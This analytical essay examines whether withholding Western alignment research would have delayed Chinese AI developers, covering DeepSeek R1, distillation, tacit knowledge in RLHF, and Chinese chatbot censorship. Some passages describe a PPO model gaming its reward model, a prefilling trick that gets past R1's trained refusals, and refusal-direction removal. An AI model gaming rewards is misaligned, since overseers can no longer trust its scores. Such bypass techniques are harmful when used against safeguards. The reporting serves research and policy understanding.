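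OpenAI's work on reasoning was in the news before 12 September. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which some staff thought was a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning, and in July 2024 on its successor, Strawberry. Counting from the first report, DeepSeek took twelve months to release its preview, rather than ten weeks. The reports contained few technical details, so this count probably makes DeepSeek look slower than it is, but it shows that the 69-day figure may be too short.

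### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's outputs

If DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's reasoning, the interval between the two models would mostly measure how quickly a company can copy a product on sale. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had proof of distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of it, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details.

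DeepSeek answered the allegation when it submitted the paper to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, including any AI-generated text there. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* states that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not deliberately added synthetic OpenAI data in the final phase of pre-training.

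Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had tried to replicate the method, and he thought their results showed that pure reinforcement learning was probably enough for very high performance.

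Tunstall's argument is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning examples. It can't establish what DeepSeek did, and DeepSeek has not published its training data. Direct copying is also less plausible because o1 hid its chain of thought and gave users only answers and summaries, while R1's initial supervised training needed complete reasoning. R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek didn't rely on copied examples, because it had no supervised stage that could have included them and was already nearly as good as R1 at mathematics.

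However, DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, whereas OpenAI complained about the use of its outputs in general. DeepSeek could have used ordinary ChatGPT answers elsewhere in V3's post-training without contradicting what it told the referees, and it reused some of V3's post-training data for R1. DeepSeek also unintentionally trained V3-Base on web text generated by OpenAI's models, and nobody has measured how much this helped. Any laboratory that trains on a recent web crawl will also take in such text, including those that replicated R1.

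Some of DeepSeek's defenders thought it had no need to copy because so much was already public. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in the same *Entrepreneur* article that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's published work. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates a rebuttal by a Chinese engineer, who argued that DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero's level without access to OpenAI's data because it could use open papers, open code and shared engineering practice. This is a plausible defence against the charge of copying, but it also implies that publication mattered, since DeepSeek would have had a harder time without the open papers.

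### AlphaFold 2 as a second case

The reproduction of AlphaFold 2 is a useful case because it avoids the dispute over copied outputs. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a protein-structure prediction competition, by a wide margin in late 2020, but DeepMind did not publish its paper or code until 15 July 2021. That same day, an academic team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which Epoch AI cites as a reproduction that took seven months.

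The team knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure directly from a set of related sequences, using attention (the central mechanism of the transformer) and a module that accounts for the geometry of three-dimensional space. It did not know the exact architecture, the loss functions or the training techniques, and it could not query AlphaFold 2 and train on the predictions, as somebody could with ChatGPT.

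RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of how well a predicted structure matches the real one, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. The team trained its model for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half the compute DeepMind used. Having less compute may explain some of the gap, but Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was also the more efficient design. The details DeepMind had withheld therefore probably helped, but it's unclear how long the team would have needed to work them out, because DeepMind published them that day.

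Like the developers of R1, the Washington laboratory was among the groups best prepared to follow. It had worked on protein structure for decades and came second at CASP14. Both cases suggest that an expert group that has seen a result and knows its general outline can reproduce most of it within months. But people remember these cases because the attempts succeeded, and nobody has a list of the groups that tried to reproduce a secret method and gave up. Seven months and four months are therefore likely to be shorter than is typical.

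### The delay that the interval limits

We know when DeepSeek succeeded without a recipe for o1, but not when it would have succeeded if OpenAI had published everything on 12 September. For InstructGPT and DPO, which were published, the unknown date is when Chinese developers would have succeeded without the papers.

If OpenAI had published its recipe on 12 September, DeepSeek could have started using it that day at the earliest. Withholding it therefore delayed DeepSeek by at most 69 days for a model it considered level with o1-preview at mathematics, and by at most 130 days for one comparable to o1. The true delay was almost certainly shorter, since DeepSeek would have needed time to train a model even with full instructions. If training had taken three months, as Epoch AI supposes for a new training run, the missing recipe could account for only about 40 of the 130 days.

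The ceiling applies to DeepSeek, and other developers might have taken longer. Baidu did not release a reasoning model, ERNIE X1, until March 2025, when it could already read DeepSeek's paper. But a slower company doesn't have to solve the problem itself once a competitor publishes the answer. Huan Sun told *Nature* that almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way. OpenAI's secret lasted only until one capable competitor worked out a comparable method and chose to publish it.

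It is much harder to say what would have happened if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. The ceiling doesn't apply there, because DeepSeek would have had no charts, no sample reasoning and no public sign that the effort would pay off. The only direct evidence comes from the months before the announcement. Reuters first reported on Q* about ten months before o1, and no other laboratory, Chinese or Western, released a comparable model in between. Several may have been partway there, since Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one within fourteen weeks of seeing o1.

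## Knowledge carried by people, code and model outputs

DeepSeek built a reasoning model without OpenAI's method, but a group can also know a method and fail to make it work. Papers leave out much of what developers need to know, and developers learn the rest from colleagues, other people's code, commercial models, or trial and error. Withholding a paper achieves less when developers can learn more in these other ways.

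### Why a recipe may not be enough

Sociologists call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two of them, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". It may be a setting that an engineer forgot to write down and can include in the next paper, or a feel for the work that she can't put into words and that others can acquire only by working with her or by practising.

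The classic evidence comes from the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970 after two years of official secrecy. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Several of the scientists had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who came from one. Four of the twelve links through which the knowledge spread were long-term moves of people. In a later book, Collins added that nobody had succeeded with help from a middleman who had never built the laser.

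One missing detail was the length of the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

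Sometimes the source laboratory didn't know what mattered either. One gave a British laboratory equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and the British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser with aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

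These scientists could usually visit somebody, so they had little reason to persist with papers alone, and Collins didn't claim that succeeding that way was impossible. He mentions in a footnote that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, though the simpler design seems not to have occurred to them.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if nuclear weapons designers died out without training successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it. Two attempts to copy the American plutonium bomb give this some support. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. The Soviet team still needed four years, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, slightly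 longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, even though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and had helped to write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack. The high-explosive castings also shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape.

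These intervals overstate the delay caused by missing know-how, because much of the work in both countries went into producing plutonium, which no document could have supplied. The documents still helped by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

Tacit knowledge should be less of an obstacle in software. A copied program is identical to the original, unlike a copied casting, and a failed training run wastes only computing time. A developer can therefore recover missing details by experiment far more cheaply than a weapons designer can, provided it has the chips and can tell when a run has failed, which turned out to be difficult with RLHF.

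### What the RLHF papers left out

In July 2023, sixteen months after OpenAI published InstructGPT, 27 researchers from Fudan University and ByteDance wrote in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) that stable RLHF training was still "a puzzle". They had the published formulas for the reward model, PPO and the drift penalty, but did not understand which details mattered.

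The difficulties began with the comparisons used to train the reward model. Annotators need guidelines for cases when two good qualities conflict. In one example, a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. One answer asked for more details, while the other confidently but wrongly described kleicha as a kind of porridge. The preference data favoured the first answer, which was unhelpful but honest, and the reward model favoured the second. In Chinese, the reward model gave a long biography of a gymnast that contained invented facts a much higher score than a short, accurate one. A published instruction to reward helpfulness and honesty doesn't settle such cases. OpenAI had printed some of its instructions to annotators in an appendix to the InstructGPT paper, so some of this knowledge was public, but a developer still had to adapt the instructions to its own users and check what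 the reward model learned from them.

Measuring how often the reward model agreed with annotators was the obvious check, but it was misleading. After 200 training steps, the model agreed with them about as often as after a full pass through the data, yet Zheng and colleagues got poor results when they used the 200-step version for reinforcement learning.

The usual measures of reinforcement learning were also misleading. With a standard version of PPO, the training loss stabilized and the reward rose, as they should in a successful run, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The model had learned to exploit the reward model with a few high-scoring patterns. Its answers became longer and more predictable, and it drifted far from its starting point. Zheng and colleagues recommended watching those three measures instead of the reward.

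They then tested the many small adjustments that reinforcement learning researchers use to keep PPO stable. One is to normalise each reward r and then clip it:

r′ = clip((r − m)/d, −δ, δ),

where m is the average reward, d is the standard deviation and δ is the limit. Suppose m is 1 and d is 2. An answer with a reward of 1.4 has a normalised reward of 0.2, and one with a suspiciously high reward of 7 has a normalised reward of 3, fifteen times as much. With δ set to 0.3, the second answer counts for only one and a half times as much as the first. This removes much of the incentive to find freak answers that the reward model happens to love.

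| Detail | What earlier researchers had reported | What the Fudan and ByteDance team found |
|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 and saw little effect | With a weight of 0.05, it was critical to long, stable training |
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | Helpful in other uses of PPO | No useful effect |
| Clipping rewards | Ineffective or even harmful in other fields | Kept training stable for a time |
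| Training the value model before PPO begins | Not standard practice | Made training more stable |

The drift penalty resembles the laser electrodes. Anthropic had published its setting and honestly reported that the penalty made little difference, but a reader who concluded that it was unimportant would have been wrong about a smaller model. Model size may not fully explain the disagreement, since the two groups also used different data and code.

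The team combined the adjustments that worked into a version of PPO that stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the resulting model's answer 62 percent of the time and the supervised model's 5 percent, with ties making up the rest. On helpfulness, the margin was much smaller, 44 percent to 30 percent. GPT-4 judged that the new model lost to ChatGPT on 24 percent of the English harmlessness prompts, compared with 45 percent for the supervised model.

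This is good evidence that the papers alone were not enough, at least for a capable university group. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies knew, because Baidu and Zhipu AI had already announced chatbots trained with RLHF and may have solved the same problems privately. The difficulty was not unique to China, since Cohere was also looking for a simpler method than PPO.

Some of the lessons were also specific to their time. Zheng and colleagues found that skipping supervised fine-tuning badly damaged the model's language, and called the stage indispensable. Eighteen months later, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero successfully without it, though with a far larger model and a different kind of reward. Practical know-how may lose most of its value after a year.

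Besides the recipe, the work relied on Western research for its base model and some of its preference data. The English experiments used Meta's LLaMA and 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, and the Chinese ones used a version of LLaMA further trained on Chinese text. For the Chinese reward model, the team hired professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs. The team could evidently produce its own preference data when it had to, but it had no comparable substitute for the base model.

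### Code

Several open-source implementations already existed when Zheng and colleagues released their code and reward models, though they complained that the absence of such implementations had held researchers back. OpenAI had published code with its 2019 work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences. TRL, a library now maintained by Hugging Face, began as a reimplementation of that work, and in April 2023 Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, which covered all three stages of InstructGPT. But a working library doesn't necessarily train a good model, and the Fudan team wanted one with the right adjustments already in place.

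Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found that much of PPO's apparent advantage came from small changes in the code, and that papers rarely discussed many of the choices that mattered. An engineer who downloads a well-tuned library gets those choices without having to know that anyone made them, much as Collins's laser builders would have if they had received a finished laser.

Chinese developers now write some of the most widely used post-training code. A mostly Chinese group started OpenRLHF in 2023, and ByteDance released veRL with the University of Hong Kong in 2024. DAPO, the improved version of GRPO, runs on veRL. Chinese laboratories therefore no longer need a Western RLHF library. OpenRLHF and veRL still use PyTorch, which Meta created, and vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. But PyTorch and vLLM are general tools for training and running models,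 and nobody proposes to withhold them over worries about alignment research.

Withholding papers would have partly closed this channel. TRL's author could reimplement OpenAI's method only because OpenAI had described it, and Microsoft built its pipeline to match InstructGPT's. Without the papers, developers would have had less to put into libraries in 2022 and 2023. Withholding papers today would make much less difference, since anyone can keep a copy of the existing code.

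### People

Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing, did perhaps more than any other institution to train the people who built China's AI industry. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) lists among the laboratory's former staff Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and ByteDance's head of technology strategy at the time. It also follows the four researchers who wrote the laboratory's 2015 ResNet paper, which made much deeper neural networks practical. All four had earned their degrees at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none seems to have lived or worked outside China before the paper. Afterwards one joined Facebook in California, two joined the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii, and the fourth helped found a self-driving car company in Beijing.

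MacroPolo thinks that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the laboratory in 1998. It is less sure what would have happened if the American government had forced Microsoft to close it in 2012. The researchers might have moved to Seattle, or they might have gone to Baidu, which opened its own deep learning institute in 2013. By then they already had the skills, so closing the laboratory would probably have mattered less than never opening it.

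The staff of the newer companies have less foreign experience. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had some experience at an American institution, so it is implausible that DeepSeek depends mainly on returnees. But Collins's study suggests that one person who has done the work can be enough to get a laboratory started, so even a small minority could have brought in crucial know-how. The proportion also doesn't show what the returnees learned. Somebody who spent a year in an American university's robotics group, for example, would not have brought back OpenAI's way of training a reward model.

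The influence of people is hard to separate from that of papers. Zhilin Yang, who co-wrote ZeroPrompt, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China, where he later founded Moonshot AI. He could have learned about instruction tuning from published papers alone, as ZeroPrompt's citations suggest, but his experience in America presumably made him quicker to see their value and act on them.

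Epoch AI reports that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But know-how that does reach China can spread quickly. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026. He reported in his newsletter, Interconnects, that researchers told him moving between laboratories was normal, much as in California. He also found that many of the core contributors were students, whom companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't take on even as interns. A student who learns to stabilise a training run at one company may take the skill to another a year later.

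Keeping papers secret wouldn't stop researchers from changing employers, and it might make those who know the unpublished methods more valuable to a competitor. A laboratory can bind its staff to confidentiality, but it can't easily stop them from using general skills in a new job. None of this evidence shows that a particular recruit brought RLHF from a Western laboratory to a Chinese one, so it is uncertain how much post-training knowledge spread this way.

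### Model outputs

A developer can also learn from a model without knowing how anyone trained it. In March 2023, Stanford researchers turned LLaMA into Alpaca, a passable assistant, by supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The examples reflected OpenAI's judgements about what makes a good answer, including much that its annotators had taught the model, but contained no information about PPO or drift penalties. Distillation can therefore replace some training know-how without transmitting it.

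In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic competes with all three companies and would benefit from tighter controls on them, so its accusation needs independent support. If the accusation is right, the volume would be large enough to matter.

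It is harder to say how much a developer gains. The best public data come from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and model sizes are in billions of active parameters.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
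| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Gains on one benchmark are a poor guide to a model's general ability. For broader evidence, Epoch AI cites the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation may be equivalent to having several times as much compute, but probably doesn't make up the tenfold difference between the leading American laboratories and their poorer competitors.

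People probably exaggerate how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. The laboratories mostly use another model's outputs as a starting point, and the largest gains in reasoning come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on their own model's attempts. Another model's answers are of little use at that stage, where progress is limited by the quality of the problems, the reliability of the program that checks the answers, and the engineering. R1-Zero was trained without any such starting point. A laboratory that lost access to Claude could pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. Chinese companies may prefer distillation just because it is cheaper.

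This argument is convincing for mathematics and code, but less so for the rest of an assistant's work. No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful, and R1-Zero was poor at following instructions and pleasing users. For those abilities, a good model's answers substitute for annotators, guidelines and a reliable reward model, all of which the Fudan team had struggled to get right. China has plenty of people who could do the annotation, but a company would need time to recruit and train them.

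Withholding papers would not prevent distillation, which depends on access to the product. Some developers also get around restrictions on access. According to Interconnects, Chinese developers who talked about building with their own companies' tools all mentioned Claude as well, although it is nominally banned in China. Developers who write code with Claude are using an American model to help build its competitors, although this is different from training on its answers.

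### Purchased data

Chinese laboratories may be able to buy the preference data and training problems that American laboratories use. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a story that its author heard repeatedly, off the record, in Beijing in early 2026. In this account, a leading American laboratory pays a vendor around $10 million for labelled data and one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese laboratories such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. People in the industry compared this to having the answer keys to a quiz.

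If this were true, a Chinese company could buy annotations made under American guidelines without seeing the guidelines, and part of its lag would depend on how long a contract lasted. But the story is unverified. The author names no vendor and presents the example as hypothetical.

The idea that Chinese laboratories can buy the best American data second-hand at a fraction of the price also fits poorly with what Lambert heard. He asked them whether they bought training environments, the sets of tasks and checks used for reinforcement learning, from the same companies as American laboratories or from Chinese equivalents. They told him that the data on offer was relatively poor and that it was often better to make their own. Researchers spent a lot of time building environments themselves, and ByteDance and Alibaba had in-house labelling teams. Laboratories might not admit to a visiting American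 that they bought second-hand data. But it would be odd for them to do this much work themselves if they could buy the best American data so cheaply.

### What the other channels imply for withholding

These channels make it less likely that withholding papers alone would have held Chinese developers back for long. But before ChatGPT went on sale, a company would have had far fewer other ways to learn a method if the paper was withheld. There were few code libraries, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had trained a large model with RLHF. The papers probably mattered most in those months, when Chinese companies also made the least use of them.

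But through these channels, Chinese developers also relied on much more Western work than the published papers. LLaMA, Anthropic's comparison data, the training researchers received at Microsoft's Beijing lab and Claude's outputs all came from American companies. Chinese laboratories could plausibly have overcome secrecy by hiring OpenAI's staff or copying ChatGPT's answers, but then they would not have invented the methods independently.

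In his Interconnects account, Lambert calls Chinese laboratories ideal fast followers, with plenty of people who are good at solving a problem once a proof of concept exists elsewhere. He attributes this partly to culture, saying that researchers willingly do unglamorous work and fight less over whose idea goes into the final model. Some technical leaders he met doubted that China would soon produce more research that opens up new fields, because that would require redesigning education and incentives.

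A reader who said he worked at one of those labs replied that the rivalry between them was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. Impressions from a short trip are weak evidence about national character. Lambert's observation about proofs of concept is more useful because it fits the timing of both ERNIE Bot and R1.

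## Which training methods political censorship needs

A company can censor a chatbot without the whole post-training stack. If the methods it needs are old or easy to devise, withholding the alignment papers would have done little to prevent the censorship, even if the papers helped Chinese developers in other ways.

### What Chinese rules require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to research that never reaches the public. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through measures such as "model optimization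 training" and report to the authorities. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, 611 services had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025.

The measures don't specify how well a model must perform. Companies can turn for that to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a 2024 predecessor that already included a keyword library and banks of test questions. The current version lists 31 risks, eight of them under "socialist core values", and sets three main tests of a model's answers.

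| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

A chatbot has to refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled must-refuse questions and no more than 15 of 300 sampled must-answer questions. The must-answer questions cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a chatbot that refuses whenever Chinese politics comes up would fail.

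The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't formally comply just by putting a filter around an uncensored model. But the standard doesn't require a particular training method. It gives safety fine-tuning as an example of a step developers might take before release, and instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to fix problems found later. The translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation text think it's unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

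### Five methods, from the simplest to the most demanding

**Keyword blocking** requires no training. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Chinese internet companies were screening users' posts under state orders long before chatbots existed, and they could apply the same lists to prompts without any alignment research. The method is crude because it reacts to a word regardless of the question. Users may also notice it. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that certain prompts made Baidu's ERNIE Bot suggest a change of topic, after which the earlier conversation disappeared from the chat history. The most likely cause is a filter outside the model.

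**Filtering the training data** takes more work but no alignment research. Under the standard, a provider must reject any source with more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content, then filter what it collects from the rest. State censorship can influence a model even if its developer filters nothing. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021, over a year before InstructGPT) compared word representations learned from Baidu's censored encyclopedia with those learned from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Simple classifiers built on the two differed on whether some political headlines were positive or negative.

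Filtering data gives a developer little control over how the model responds to questions about the missing subject. One Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. They note that such errors can come from deliberate filtering or from training data that happened to include too little about the subject.

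**Classifiers on inputs and outputs** are models that label a text as acceptable or not. They can take a whole sentence into account, so they should block fewer harmless questions than a keyword list. To build one, a company needs labelled examples and a reasonably good language model. The language model may well be based partly on Western research, such as Google's BERT, but that isn't alignment research. In 2025 China's internet regulator reported that companies including 360 had improved their "semantic recognition models" to block political and pornographic content more accurately.

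**Supervised fine-tuning on approved answers** is the first of these methods to use the post-training stack. The developer adds sensitive questions to the training data, paired with refusals or acceptable answers. FLAN and InstructGPT helped Chinese developers build assistants, but a company that already has an assistant needs no new method to train it on approved answers.

**Preference training** depends most clearly on Western alignment papers. To censor a model this way, a developer has annotators, or a model applying a written policy, choose the more politically acceptable of two answers. Without the papers on RLHF, DPO and constitutional AI, a Chinese company would have had to invent this method, but not the other four.

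### Censorship in the weights

A company's filters no longer apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, but behaviour learned in training remains in the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 censors its answers even when run this way. The paper's dataset contains 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, excluding any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. In 97.3 percent of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and produced a stock statement favourable to China, for instance that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. In the other 2.7 percent, it refused outright.

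The researchers had selected those prompts for being censored, so they generated 2,880 new questions to measure how often R1 censors, with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. Its lowest rate was on the Great Leap Forward, where it censored two-thirds of the questions.

Data filtering can't explain most of R1's censorship. When Naseh and colleagues made R1 begin its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, it gave a full answer to 97.86 percent of the prompts it had censored. The model had evidently learned to withhold answers it was able to give.

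DeepSeek's V3 censored 13.4 percent of the same prompts, while the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored 0.3 percent or less. DeepSeek had trained those six on the supervised data from the third stage of R1's training. If stock political answers had been at all common in that data, the smaller models should have learned them. R1's censorship therefore probably came from the reinforcement learning that followed, which used a reward model for safety, or from a step that DeepSeek hasn't described. This is an inference from the low figures, but it suggests that R1 may have acquired its censorship through a descendant of RLHF.

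In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) also found signs that post-training was responsible for political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the base model to match the post-trained model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. Prompts about subjects sensitive in China stood out in Qwen, but not in a control test on Meta's Llama 2. They do not claim that Alibaba installed the behaviour deliberately.

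It is harder to measure what companies add when they host a model themselves. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's official service and found few outright refusals, but 11.1 percent of valid answers left out topic keywords that had appeared in the model's reasoning. Its prompts differed from those in *R1dacted*, so comparing the two studies' results would not isolate the effect of DeepSeek's filters.

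### Comparisons between countries

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, ERNIE Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models refused much less often on the 30 least sensitive questions, so general caution or weak technology can't fully explain the gap. Switching to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, which suggests that censored Chinese-language data isn't the whole explanation either.

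Of the Chinese models in the study, only ChatGLM was released before the interim measures took effect. Its developer, Zhipu AI, had announced a version trained with RLHF that March, so its low refusal rate is unlikely to be because Zhipu lacked the technique. The timing of the rules may explain the low rate, though Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, varied the request within each model, which avoided some of the problems of comparing companies. Chinese models were more likely to refuse help with a political activity set in China than with the same activity set in a foreign or fictional country. Whether a request would help people organise affected refusals more than whether it opposed the government, and the models tended to refuse help even with peaceful rallies supporting the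 government. This matches earlier research on how Chinese censors treat social media. Liu and colleagues can't separate trained behaviour from filters on the service, but they also found the China-specific gap in open-weight models.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) conflicts with this. It found that both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political prompts that had little malicious intent, and that the country concerned did not affect the pattern of refusals. However, its prompts came from material censored in various places, so the test may be too broad to detect a sensitivity specific to China.

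Refusals are also only part of political bias. Hobbyists often stop open models from refusing by removing an internal direction associated with refusal. According to *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), this leaves the models' bias about Taiwan in place. The paper also cites a benchmark on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed all ten questions about Taiwan when they were written in the traditional characters used there, but only one when they were written in the mainland's simplified characters. Western models have a milder version of the problem. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. No Chinese regulator supervised their post-training, so the most likely source is the text they learned from.

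### The case for preference training

The alignment papers could still matter a good deal if they made censorship more effective. When a model refuses to answer, users can see that the company is hiding something and look elsewhere. They are less able to notice a fluent answer that leaves out the massacre, which is most likely to mislead people who know little about the subject. Such an answer also fits Ball and Hackemann's definition of misuse better than a refusal does, because users can't see the decision to censor and so can't contest it.

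Preference training is well suited to producing such answers. An annotator can prefer the official line to a forbidden answer on one question, and a full answer to a needless refusal on another. The reward model can then apply both preferences to questions that nobody anticipated. A Chinese company that has to pass both the must-refuse and must-answer tests faces much the same conflict that Anthropic faced between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's 2022 paper describes a solution. Written principles are also easy to edit when the official line changes, although retraining a model every week would be far less practical than updating a keyword list.

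Chinese models seem to be moving away from plain refusal. DeepSeek refused less often than Baichuan in Pan and Xu's tests, but about 22 percent of its answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 8 percent of Baichuan's. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models shifted from refusing to deflecting when the conversation was in Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images.

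Yet most of the censorship researchers have measured is clumsy. R1 recites slogans, and DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao. Chinese developers have had the RLHF papers for years, so either they find subtle steering difficult or regulators don't demand it. The studies may also miss the most skilful censorship, because subtle omissions are much harder to count than slogans.

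### How far supervised examples go

Supervised fine-tuning can produce R1's style of censorship with very few censored examples. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan, then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan. Ten randomly chosen stock answers led the model to censor 82 percent of its replies, and thirty led it to censor 95.5 percent. Ten copies of a fixed refusal led it to censor 98.5 percent. Adding thirty stock answers changed the model's mathematics and science scores only slightly, from 84.6 to 81.2 percent on MATH and from 41.9 to 43.4 percent on GPQA.

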